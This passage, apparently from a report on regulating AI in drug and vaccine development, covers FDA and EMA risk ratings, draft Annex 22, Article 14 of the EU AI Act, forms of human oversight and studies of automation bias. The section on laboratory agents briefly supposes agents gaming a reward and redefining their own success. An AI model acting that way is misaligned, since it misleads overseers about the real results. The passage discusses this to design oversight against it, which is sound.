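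Step 2 is to define the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering the question. For Drug A, the model's role is to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other characteristics recorded before dosing. Its scope is wide because the sponsor proposes using the model alone to decide who goes home. The description must also state whether other evidence, such as animal studies or a second test, will be used to answer the question.

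In step 3 the company assesses model risk by combining two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. Model risk is high for Drug A because both ratings are high. There is no evidence besides the model's output, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

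The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence based on the question, regardless of how they use the model. They should consider how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Drug A's sponsor could not use its model's accuracy to justify a lower rating, because the rating determines how much proof of accuracy the sponsor needs.

The second example, Drug B, is an injectable medicine in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI camera system to check whether the fill level of every vial meets the volume specification. A wrong answer could cause medication errors, for instance if a nurse could not draw the labelled amount from a vial, so the consequence is high. But before releasing each batch, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials by an independent method. Because the camera does not decide the release alone, the FDA rates its influence as low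 and the model risk as medium.

The remaining steps depend on the details of each project, and the FDA gives no worked examples of them. Step 4 is a plan for establishing credibility. It describes the model, its data, how the developers trained it and how they will test it. If a person will review the output, the plan should cover how well the person and the model perform together. The FDA may ask for very little of this for a low-risk model, but it may ask for all of it and more when the risk is high, and it then expects stricter thresholds for acceptable performance.

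The company then carries out the plan (step 5) and reports the results, including any departures from the plan (step 6). It may submit the report to the FDA or keep it for inspectors, and the agency recommends that the company agree with it early on which to do.

Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If the evidence falls short, the company can test the model more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or narrow the proposed use. It can also use other evidence so that the model has less influence. For example, the sponsor of Drug A could have a physician examine each low-risk participant before discharge. Adding other evidence may be much cheaper than building a better model, so companies have a reason to choose it even when that evidence is weak.

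The draft may still change. Eglovitch (2026) wrote in *DIA*, a report from an industry conference in June, that the FDA had received more than 1,400 comments and was working through them. But regulators have already settled much of the vocabulary in M15, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and industry write common technical guidelines. The EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect in the EU on 23 July, and the FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) is the non-binding American version. M15 covers computer modelling that informs drug development, including machine learning, so it would apply to a model that helps choose a vaccine dose.

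M15 requires the developer to justify every rating of low, medium or high. A model that is the only source of support for a decision should generally get a high influence rating. Where influence and consequence differ, EMA's text allows the more influential of the two to determine the overall rating. A camera like Drug B's is outside M15's usual scope, but the same reasoning could raise its rating from medium to high. Two careful companies may reach different ratings from the same facts, because the ratings are judgements.

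M15 adds a rating for "model impact", meaning how far the approach departs from what regulators normally expect. Using a model to justify skipping a dose-finding trial would rate high on impact.

### Four uses in vaccine work

The table applies the method to four hypothetical uses. The first resembles the norovirus shortlist, and the second is the choice between 10, 30 and 100 micrograms.

| Use and question of interest | Context of use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
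|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking antigens: which 4 of 60 designs should go into mice? | The model ranks all 60. Scientists adjust the list for stability and strain coverage | Medium: scientists can swap designs but have few measurements of their own | Low: a poor antigen usually costs the company a mouse study | Low |
| Choosing a dose: which of three doses should Phase 2 volunteers receive? | The model analyses antibody results from Phase 1. The team also sees the raw results and the side effects | Medium: people have already received all three doses, so the team can compare them without the model | High: hundreds of volunteers receive the dose, and a bad choice could harm them or leave them poorly protected | High |
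| Replacing a potency test: is this batch strong enough to release? | The model predicts potency from production data. Nobody measures it | High: there is no other evidence of potency | High: a weak batch could leave thousands of people unprotected without their knowing | High |
| Sorting safety reports: do new reports point to an unknown side effect? | The model ranks the reports, and assessors start at the top | Low if assessors soon read every report; high if they never read the low-ranked ones | High: a missed pattern means that more people suffer the same harm | Medium or high |

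The dose rating depends on the model choosing among doses that people have already received. If the model recommended 60 micrograms because it predicted nearly the same antibody response as 100 with fewer side effects, the team would have much less evidence to check the prediction against, since no volunteer has had that dose. The model's influence would rise to high, even though the model and its training data had not changed.

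A potency test measures whether a vaccine has its intended biological effect. Some potency tests use animals and take weeks, so a manufacturer might want to replace one with a model's prediction. The manufacturer could start by running the model alongside the test and releasing batches based on the test result. The model would then have low influence and medium risk, as in the Drug B example. Running both would also produce evidence for replacing the test later, but that evidence may be limited. If the first 50 batches were all strong, the results would show that the model classifies strong batches correctly, but not that it can identify a weak one.

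When a model sorts safety reports, its risk grade depends on how the company words the question. If the question were only which report an assessor should open first, the model would have high influence, because it alone sets the order, but the consequence would look trivial. The decision to grade is whether to investigate a possible side effect, because that decision affects people. Outsiders are also least likely to check this use of a model in advance. The FDA notes that companies generally keep their safety-monitoring procedures for inspectors rather than submitting them, so a company could grade its own sorting model and use it for years before anyone at the agency read its reasoning.

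### What the EMA and the FDA ask for jointly

The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) lists the ten principles that the two agencies published in January 2026. AI should be human-centric by design (1), and its development and use should follow a risk-based approach (2). It should meet legal, technical and regulatory standards, including GxP (3), and have a clear context of use (4). Experts in the technology and in the field should work together throughout (5). Developers should keep traceable records of data and analytical decisions (6) and follow good practice in designing models (7). They should assess performance in proportion to risk (8), and monitor and re-evaluate the system on a schedule (9). Users and patients should get plain information on what the system does and its limitations (10).

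Principle 2 calls for "proportionate validation, risk mitigation, and oversight", based on the context of use and the model risk. The same reasoning is behind the FDA's seven steps, but the ten principles contain no scale for grading risk and no worked examples. A company deciding how much testing its dose model needs would have to use the FDA draft or M15.

Under Principle 8, which has more direct practical effects, an assessment should cover "the complete system including human-AI interactions". The FDA draft recommends the same when there is a human in the loop. Suppose a sorting model puts 95 of every 100 important safety reports near the top of the queue, but the assessors, used to false alarms, dismiss 10 of those 95. The system as a whole catches 85, and the company should compare that figure with its target. A test of the model alone would miss this loss, as well as any gain from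 assessors finding some of the five reports that the model ranked too low.

### What the EMA asks for in high-risk uses

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) gives advice on machine learning from discovery to safety monitoring. Like the FDA, the agency holds that risk depends on the context of use and on how much influence the AI has. It distinguishes uses with "high patient risk", where errors affect safety, from uses with "high regulatory impact", which have substantial regulatory consequences, for instance by affecting the main result of a late-stage trial. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), the agency adopted these terms instead of "high risk" because the EU AI Act had given that phrase a specific legal meaning.

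A model's risk to patients can differ from its effect on the regulatory decision. A model that decides which volunteers in a Phase 3 trial count as having caught the disease may never endanger anyone in the trial, but it helps produce the efficacy figure on which the licence depends. The FDA's single rating for decision consequence can also cover such a case, but a company that considers only physical harm might rate the consequence too low.

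For either kind of use, the EMA expects much more than a summary of the model's accuracy. In a clinical trial, regulators may ask for the full model architecture, the training data, the development logs and a description of the data processing, unless the agency has already qualified the method for that context of use. Developers should test the model on newly collected data that represent its future use. Any significant change to the supporting software or hardware calls for a new evaluation. The agency prefers transparent models, whose workings people can follow, but may accept an opaque one if the developer shows that transparent ones perform unsatisfactorily.

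If another company supplies the model, it should have provided the same details through the EMA's qualification process for the specific context of use. A vaccine developer using a general-purpose language model to set doses would probably struggle to meet this condition, because the model's maker did not build it for that task and may not want to disclose its training data.

The EMA supports the table's high rating for dosing. It considers data analysis in early trials often low-risk, but names dosing and treatment assignment as uses that can carry high patient risk. In late-stage trials, the sponsor must freeze and document the model before anyone sees which participants received the vaccine, and the EMA does not accept a model that keeps learning during the trial.

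The agency is less strict about safety monitoring. It would let models keep learning while they classify reports and score their severity, provided that the company validates, monitors and documents them. This is reasonable if assessors eventually read every report. But if they skip the low-ranked ones, a model that keeps learning can change which reports go unread without anyone approving the change. The paper does not distinguish between these two cases.

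The paper is less clear about individualised cancer vaccines. The EMA's discussion of precision medicine includes the design of new product variants for individual patients, but the uses it expressly rates as high on both counts are those affecting a medicine's indication or dosage. An algorithm that selects a patient's neoantigens determines what the product contains, which is at least as consequential as its dosage, so a developer would be wise to assume the high rating applies.

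The EMA is aiming for 2027 to issue more specific European guidance on AI in clinical development, according to its notes of a June meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). Participants stressed the need to align it with M15 and the FDA draft. EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's federation, also wants oversight that is risk-based and calibrated to the context of use, but industry was still asking at the meeting how to define the risk categories.

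### Antigen design and the limits of later tests

The FDA draft excludes discovery, the stage at which AI has the most influence on a vaccine's design. Defenders of this exclusion usually argue that later tests catch bad candidates, as when the mouse study led the Cambridge team to prefer an edited version to its core design.

Later stages can catch an antigen that fails to provoke an immune response, because they all measure that response. They cannot catch the model's mistake when it rejects a good antigen. If the best of 60 designs is ranked 40th, nobody makes it and no later test reveals the loss. In an epidemic, that loss could lead to deaths, although regulators would have no bad product to examine. A company can reduce this risk cheaply by adding one or two randomly chosen low-ranked designs to the mouse study. If they do as well as the top-ranked designs, the ranking has little value.

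Later tests can also miss some faults in the antigen the model chooses. Suppose a model screens designs for resemblance to human proteins, which could provoke an immune attack on the body, and it passes a design that causes such an attack in one recipient in 100,000. A Phase 3 trial would probably miss a harm that rare, so the model's consequence rating should be high, even though scientists use it years before the first injection.

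A model can also carry a bias from its training data into the finished vaccine. The molecules that display protein fragments to immune cells differ between people, so a model trained mostly on data from one population may favour fragments that work poorly in another. A trial that recruits only from the first population would not show the problem.

No trial can test a vaccine against a virus that has not yet emerged, though laboratories can test whether antibodies block known relatives of SARS-CoV-2. If a developer claimed that a vaccine would protect against future viruses, the design model might be a large part of the evidence.

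The EMA handles AI in discovery better than the FDA draft, which excludes it. The EMA accepts that such AI can have low regulatory impact when poor performance affects only the developer. But if the results become part of the evidence for regulators, it says the developer should follow the principles for non-clinical work and review all models and datasets for bias, including bias against less common genotypes. The FDA's exclusion is defensible for a model that only shortlists antigens by predicted immune response. Developers should still use the FDA's seven steps for models that predict rare harms or protection that no trial can measure.

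### When a second source lowers the rating

The FDA's method lets a sponsor lower a model's influence rating by pointing out that a person or another test also contributes to the decision. The Drug B example depends on this. However, the second source may lower the rating while contributing little to the decision.

The chance that an error gets past both the model and a second source of evidence is the chance that the model misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second source misses it *given that the model has*. Suppose a potency model passes 5 of every 100 weak batches and a laboratory test passes 10 of every 100. If the weak batches that the model passes are no harder than others for the test to catch, only 0.5 in 100 will get past both. But if the model and the test rely on the same faulty measurement of protein content, the test may pass every weak batch that the model passes.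 All 5 will then get through, and the test adds no protection even though it catches 90 per cent of weak batches on its own.

The independence of a check therefore depends on where its evidence comes from, so adding a second person or program is not enough. If the statistician in the dose example had dropped the volunteers over 65, a second model fitted to the same reduced data would agree with the first, as would an executive who read only the statistician's report. A physician with the original list of volunteers could notice who was missing. Similarly, a state laboratory that runs its own potency tests on a vaccine provides an independent check on a potency model, but a laboratory that only reviews the manufacturer's records may be reading the model's predictions.

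The second source must also be able to detect the error that matters. Drug B's sample testing is independent of the camera, but the factory might measure only 20 vials from a batch of 10,000. That sample will reveal a badly set pump that underfills every vial. If an occasional blockage underfills 1 per cent of the vials, however, the chance that all 20 sampled vials are correctly filled is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Catching scattered faults is a main reason for inspecting every vial, and for those faults the camera has nearly all the influence. The low rating in the FDA's example is therefore fair for a fault that affects the whole batch but too low for a scattered one.

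When a model ranks safety reports, assessors who read only the top of the queue will miss any that the model wrongly ranked low, however skilled they are. Reading a random 2 per cent of the low-ranked reports helps to estimate how often the model errs, but it is a poor way to find a rare side effect. If five low-ranked reports describe the same new reaction, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of including none of them.

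A potency test whose result arrives six weeks after release should not reduce the influence rating for the release decision. The result can support a recall, but it cannot stop people from receiving a weak vaccine in the meantime.

The FDA mentions in a footnote that some risk-management tools consider how easily people can detect a harm, but its own method has no separate rating for this. M15 requires a written justification, which gives regulators an opportunity to ask about detection. A sponsor that wants a lower rating because "a physician reviews the output" should state what information the physician has that the model lacks, which errors that information would expose, and how often physicians have caught such errors in a test. Without those answers, the sponsor should rate the model's influence as if no physician reviewed the output.

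## Forms of human oversight

A sponsor that writes "a physician reviews the output" could mean that the physician checks every prediction, looks at a chart of the predictions once a month, or approved the model for use two years ago. The physician would catch different mistakes in each case.

### Three forms

A human in the loop reviews each output before it takes effect. For example, an assessor reads a side-effect report and corrects the software's coding before the report enters the database. A human on the loop monitors the system while it acts by itself, and can intervene. For example, an operator watches a camera system's reject rate and can stop the filling line. A human in command decides whether the organisation should use the system at all, for which tasks and within what limits. For example, a head of safety lets software code reports of sore arms but not reports of deaths.

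The names come from ethics guidelines that the European Commission published in 2019. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) applies them to safety monitoring. It is non-binding advice from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose working groups bring together regulators, drug companies and academics. The report describes a human in the loop as the "capability" for human intervention in every decision cycle. Read literally, that would include a system that people can override but never do. The stricter definition, which requires the review to happen, is more useful to anyone who wants to count the reviewer as a safeguard.

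Reviewing every output cannot replace monitoring. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that built an AI tool to grade deviations, the recorded departures from procedure that a factory must investigate. The quality team approved each grade, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared sites and found that one had never had a deviation graded above medium. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words such as "sterile", it scored the event low or medium, and some of those events should have been scored high. The reviewers missed the pattern because they saw one deviation at a time. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at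 a site whose data it was not trained on, and that decision is made by the people in command.

Oversight is also different from sign-off. An operator who watches the reject rate all night and never stops the line has overseen thousands of decisions without approving any of them. A data safety monitoring board can review a trial for two years without approving anything, because it only makes recommendations. Conversely, an executive who signs a dose rationale without reading it has approved the dose without overseeing the model. Sign-off leaves a signature with one date and one meaning, whereas oversight leaves a series of checks, alarms, overrides and stoppages. A company that keeps only the signatures can show an inspector who approved a model, but not whether anyone was watching it at a given time.

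### The exchange in draft Annex 22

The draft annex on AI to the EU's GMP guide lets a manufacturer test a model less if a person checks its outputs, but the manufacturer must then treat that person's work as part of the process. Two clauses set out these rules in *Annex 22*, the version from PIC/S, the international scheme of medicines inspectorates that consulted on the draft with the European Commission.

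Clause 3.3 applies where a model informs a human operator's decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model. The description of the model's intended use must include the operator's responsibility. An expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for that description, and the company must approve it before acceptance testing starts. The company must also monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the company should keep records of human review. This review may involve checking every output according to a written procedure, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

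For the deviation tool, the company might write that a quality specialist reads the full incident description, grades the event before seeing the tool's grade, and records a reason for any difference. It could test consistency by giving every specialist the same 20 old deviations twice a year. If two specialists disagree on six of them, the safeguard depends on which specialist is on duty. In Bhandari's view this is the harder half of the exchange, since companies routinely test software but are less used to proving that their reviewers are consistent.

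The draft does not specify how much testing a reviewer can replace. Clause 4.3 partly answers this by requiring a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. A company therefore has to measure how well its staff do the job before it introduces the model. The clause sets this standard for the model, but when a company relies on a model and a reviewer together, it would be natural to apply the standard to their combined performance. If specialists working alone grade 92 per cent of deviations correctly, and a reviewer working with the model grades 88 per cent correctly, introducing the model has made grading less accurate, however thorough the records are.

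Clause 3.3 also has a gap, because it requires monitoring of the operator only where testing "has been diminished". A company that tests its model fully and adds a reviewer anyway would not have to show that the reviewer performs well. That is acceptable as long as the company doesn't cite the reviewer as a reason to rate the model's influence lower.

The draft annex's wording may change. According to EMA notes from a February 2026 meeting, the consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. The exchange is also unavailable for language models in critical manufacturing tasks, because the draft would exclude them from those tasks.

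### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the most detailed legal description of an overseer's position, although it rarely applies to vaccine work. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, broadly the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider either builds the safeguards into the system or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

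As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

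Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do, so it does not generally require anyone to review each output. A person on the loop with a working stop button could satisfy it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that Article 26(2) also requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority.

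These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, as the National Law Review reported. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates.

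Most vaccine-development uses will stay outside Article 14 even then, for two reasons. First, Article 2(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI built specifically and solely for scientific research. This exempts a model that a laboratory builds only to rank antigens, but not a general-purpose chatbot that a scientist uses for the same task, because the chatbot was not developed specifically for research. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25*, the exemption is meant to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research, but any other AI used for research remains under the Act.

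The recital also mentions "product-oriented research", which refers to research on AI systems before they reach the market or enter service. An AI system is therefore not exempt merely because a company uses it to develop a vaccine.

The second reason is that a system can fall under the Act without being high-risk. The list includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the regulated products include medical devices and machinery. Making medicines and monitoring their safety are not on the list. A vaccine manufacturer's software for screening job applicants could therefore come under Article 14 while its software for ranking side-effect reports does not. There may be borderline exceptions, for instance if regulators treated an algorithm that selects a cancer patient's vaccine targets as a medical device.

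Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, whether or not those systems are high-risk. For systems that are not high-risk, a vaccine company can also use Article 14 as a voluntary checklist, since the five abilities it lists are reasonable to want for anyone monitoring a model in a factory or a safety department.

### Sorting safety reports

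CIOMS holds that some human oversight is always necessary in safety monitoring. If a company wants to run any part of the process with nobody in or on the loop, it should justify this with a risk assessment and have other safeguards. The amount of oversight should change with experience. A company might start by having people check a high percentage of outputs, then check fewer if the software performs well against preset indicators and experts' reviews of samples support the change. If the software later fails, the checks should increase again. For example, if an algorithm for spotting serious reactions misses some, staff could read every report it has classed as non-serious until they understand the fault.

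Two of the report's case studies are at opposite ends of this range. In the first, a drug company tried using OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract data from safety documents. Four experienced professionals processed a set of cases, some by hand and some with fields that the model had filled in. Using the model saved an estimated 39 per cent of the time, or about 20 minutes per case, even though people checked everything it extracted. The saving was still large because reviewers could compare each entry with the highlighted passage in the original document. On average, the model extracted about 69 data points per case, and people corrected between two and three of them. However, the trial was small, and the count of corrections includes only the errors that reviewers noticed.

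In the second case, a regulatory agency uses software to find duplicates, which are multiple reports of the same event in the same patient. The software has screened more than 30 million old reports and handles about 8,000 new ones a day, too many for people to confirm its results. Medical reviewers can check the suspected duplicates when they study a series of cases. The agency also excludes suspected duplicates from its statistical searches for new side effects, without anyone checking them individually. According to CIOMS, the agency has no solid quality assurance plan yet, and nobody has investigated how the software affects those searches.

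The same case study claims that having "humans-in-command" removes any risk for the case-series work. By the report's definitions, reviewers who confirm groupings are in the loop, not in command, and no form of review removes all risk. With vaccines, the main concern is a false match. In a mass campaign, many people of similar age receive the same product in the same week, and two may report the same rare reaction. If the software merges their reports, the statistical search counts one case instead of two.

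When a model ranks reports by urgency, its output takes effect when a report goes to the bottom of the queue and stays there. Reviewing each output before it takes effect would therefore mean reading every report promptly. A company receiving 100 reports a day can do that, and the model then changes only the order of work. In an epidemic, the number may rise to several thousand, which may be more than staff can read in time. CIOMS lists emergency public health use and novel substances among the high-risk contexts, so a new vaccine in a mass campaign needs especially close oversight at a time when staff are least able to provide it.

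The company can prepare for this by dividing the reports before the model sees them. Simple fixed rules, not the model, would pick out every report of a death, a hospital admission or a reaction absent from the product information, and people would read all of these. Such rules miss badly written reports, so staff also need to monitor the rest as a group. They could compare the reactions, ages and batch numbers in each week's low-ranked reports with those from earlier weeks. Ten low-ranked reports of fainting from one batch may be significant even if each is unremarkable alone. As the person in command, the head of safety should decide beforehand what backlog or error rate would end the arrangement.

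### Inspecting vials

If a camera system inspects a batch of 20,000 vials, having a person check every result would amount to inspecting the batch manually. As a compromise, under clause 9.2 of draft Annex 22, the manufacturer should consider having the model mark a vial "undecided", instead of passing or rejecting it, when its confidence in the result is very low. If 1 per cent of the batch is undecided, an inspector who spends ten seconds on each of those 200 vials needs a little over half an hour.

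An inspector who reviews only the vials the model is unsure about never sees a cracked vial that the model accepts with high confidence. Rechecking the rejected vials does not catch it either. The person doing the recheck may recover good vials, which saves money, or wrongly return a defective one to the batch, but cannot find a defect among the vials that passed. A company that describes this recheck as human oversight should make clear that it improves yield but does not protect patients.

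Monitoring is the main protection against missed defects. The draft requires regular checks of the system's performance and gives a change in lighting as an example of a possible problem. Suppose the operator runs 50 vials with known defects through the line on every shift. The camera normally catches 98 per cent of them, but an ageing lamp has reduced this to 90 per cent. If the operator stops the line whenever the camera misses four or more of the 50, the test will catch the fault on about three shifts in four, and the chance of catching it within two shifts is about 94 per cent. The same rule will stop a system that is working properly on about one shift in 50.

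The operator needs the power to stop the line and to hold the vials that passed since the last successful test, because some of them may be defective. The procedure should state who decides whether to inspect those vials again. Human-in-command oversight starts earlier, when the quality unit has to decide which products and containers the camera may inspect. A system tested on clear liquid in glass may be useless for a cloudy vaccine in plastic syringes.

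### AI agents in the laboratory

A laboratory could have AI agents propose antigen designs, robots make and test them, and the agents use the results to propose the next set. The agents may exchange thousands of messages a week, and no scientist will read them all. CIOMS warns that multi-agent systems bring distinct risks, because each agent has some autonomy and a failure in one can cascade through the others. For example, if one agent misreads the units of a binding measurement, a second may rank the designs incorrectly and a third may order more of the worst ones.

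The Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described in *Nature* in 2025, is a documented case of part of this cycle. One language-model agent acted as principal investigator and another as critic in meetings with a team of scientist agents. Their task was to design binders for recent variants of SARS-CoV-2. The agents chose to work on nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and to modify four existing ones instead of designing new ones. They also chose the software and built it into a design process that produced 92 candidates.

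People made the decisions at the start and end of the project. They chose the problem, set the meeting agendas and gave high-level feedback, and they made the proteins and tested them in the laboratory. Two of the nanobodies bound better to recent variants while still binding strongly to the original virus's spike. Agents could divide the work of designing a vaccine antigen in much the same way, although a nanobody is not one.

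In that study, people had to do the laboratory work to turn any design into a physical protein, which gave them a natural point at which to stop. An automated laboratory removes this pause, so its owners have to add one. If the agents propose 96 designs a week, a scientist can check the list for designs that are hazardous, pointless or outside the agreed project before the robots make anything. This provides review in the loop at the most important step, without requiring the scientist to read the agents' messages.

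Monitoring should include a measure that the agents are not trying to improve. Agents rewarded for binding strength may gradually produce proteins that bind well but fall apart in storage. A weekly stability test on a few designs would reveal this, as long as the agents do not use the results to choose designs. The people in command set the limits. They might let agents alter a fragment of a viral protein but not a whole virus, cap the budget, and require a new human decision before any design goes into animals. Only they should be able to change the goal, because an agent that can redefine success can always claim to have succeeded.

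Medicines regulation requires very little of this oversight in antigen discovery, which has no GxP code. An agent system built only for research would probably fall under the AI Act's research exemption, although the general-purpose language model it runs on would not. The laboratory's own management therefore has to set the limits.

### What makes an overseer's role real

A job description can put someone in the loop without giving them any chance of changing the outcome. Overseers need time, competence, information, authority to refuse and a workable alternative to the model's output. A company could easily remove some of these from its safety department, for example, while keeping the overseers' job titles.

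The department receives 160 reports a day. Twenty assessors used to process them by hand, spending about 50 minutes on each report. The company introduces a model that extracts the data and cuts the team to six. Each assessor now has about 27 reports a day, with roughly 16 minutes for each. The time saved in the GPT-4 trial implies that professionals in that trial still needed about half an hour per case with the model's help. The six assessors will have to skim, even though the procedure still requires a person to check every field.

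Assessors' competence will also change. CIOMS expects automation to make the safety workforce smaller and possibly less experienced, and it recommends training staff on a system's known weaknesses. People usually learn to recognise an odd report by processing hundreds of ordinary ones, and the model takes over that work. To maintain this skill, the company could have each assessor process a few reports a week without the model's help. It would also need to measure how often even skilled reviewers catch the model's errors.

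The assessors need to see the original report, not only the extracted fields, and to know which kinds of report the model handles badly. Somebody also needs to see the outputs sorted by site, product and month, information that the quality team in Bhandari's example lacked.

An overseer has authority if they can refuse approval without first persuading the person who would benefit from it. In a factory, it makes sense to let any operator stop the inspection line but only the quality unit restart it. Unnecessary stops will lose some production time, but every restart will need the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for output. CIOMS wants safety staff to be empowered to challenge a system's results, but this will have little effect if managers count every challenge as a delay.

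Companies most easily overlook the need for another way to do the model's work if it is switched off. Suppose the head of safety finds that the model has been leaving doses out of reports and wants to stop using it. About 160 reports arrive each day, and six people working by hand can process about 50, so the backlog will grow by about 110 a day. EU rules allow 15 days for submitting serious reports, and the company will soon start to miss that deadline. The head of safety will therefore be very reluctant to switch off the model, despite having full authority to do so.

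CIOMS recommends including AI components in the business continuity plan, especially those in critical processes. For this department, the plan could name contract assessors who already have training and access, and specify which reports to process first. The company should rehearse the plan, for instance by switching the model off for one working day each quarter and counting the reports left unprocessed at the end of the day.

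## How well human reviewers catch model errors

Even a reviewer with enough time, information and authority will miss some of a model's mistakes, and a company that relies on one needs to know how many. Automation bias can lead reviewers to miss errors in two ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. For example, a reviewer might never open a report of a side effect because the software ranked it last, or might accept the wrong code for the side effect.

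Most of the recent experiments tested doctors making diagnoses. None tested vaccine staff, so how far the results apply to them depends on how closely their work resembles the tasks tested.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half were randomly assigned to receive unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 per cent for the first group and 73.3 per cent for the second. After adjustment, the difference was 14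 percentage points.

That average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the harm was confined to the other three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each of them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so the loss may have been larger among those who read the wrong advice. A safety physician does similar work when deciding whether a short report of chest pain describes heart inflammation, and this trial is the most relevant to that job. It also suggests that a training course is not enough protection.

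*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that measured how often doctors went along with a wrong answer. Each of the 101 US radiologists received 20 real cases with scans. A control group worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the output.

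When the model gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 25 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. They did so in 30 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning. With the ranked list, they matched the model's wrong first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the model made different mistakes in each format. It was wrong on four cases when it reasoned step by step and on seven when it ranked diagnoses. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided, and those who rejected the model's answer did not always find the right one.

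Spitzer and colleagues' result matters for any vaccine task in which software offers a list of options. A coding tool that suggests five medical terms for a reaction may lead assessors to choose one of them even when the right term isn't listed.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result for doctors. When 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, while correct ones helped a great deal. In a separate experiment, 623 lay people had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points when they saw only the prediction and by 21.1 points when a language model explained it.

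The physicians' resilience can be explained at least partly by their low accuracy without AI. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. A skilled vial inspector or safety assessor starts far higher, so their accuracy could fall further. Xu and colleagues attribute the resilience to expertise. The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more, is better evidence that experience helps.

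Doctors can also fail to learn from results that contradict a model. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as having high or low sensitivity to a drug. In both groups, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, so the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered. They still gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "high" patients and 56 per cent of the "low" ones, and at the end rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

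A model that labels trial volunteers as strong or weak responders to a vaccine could have the same effect on the people who read the results. Random assignment gives some protection because investigators cannot choose whom to vaccinate. Safety monitoring lacks this protection. If assessors mainly investigate the reports a model ranks highly, most of the real side effects they find will be in those reports, and the ranking will look accurate even if it isn't.

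### Earlier findings and contrary evidence

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which found the largest known effect. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The radiologists were choosing one of a few risk categories with a suggested category on the screen, which closely resembles grading a manufacturing deviation as low, medium or high.

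Wrong advice may mislead reviewers whether or not it is labelled as AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whatever its supposed source, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). A vaccine company therefore has the same problem when a junior assessor drafts a grade and a senior one approves it. A model makes the problem worse mainly by repeating one mistake thousands of times.

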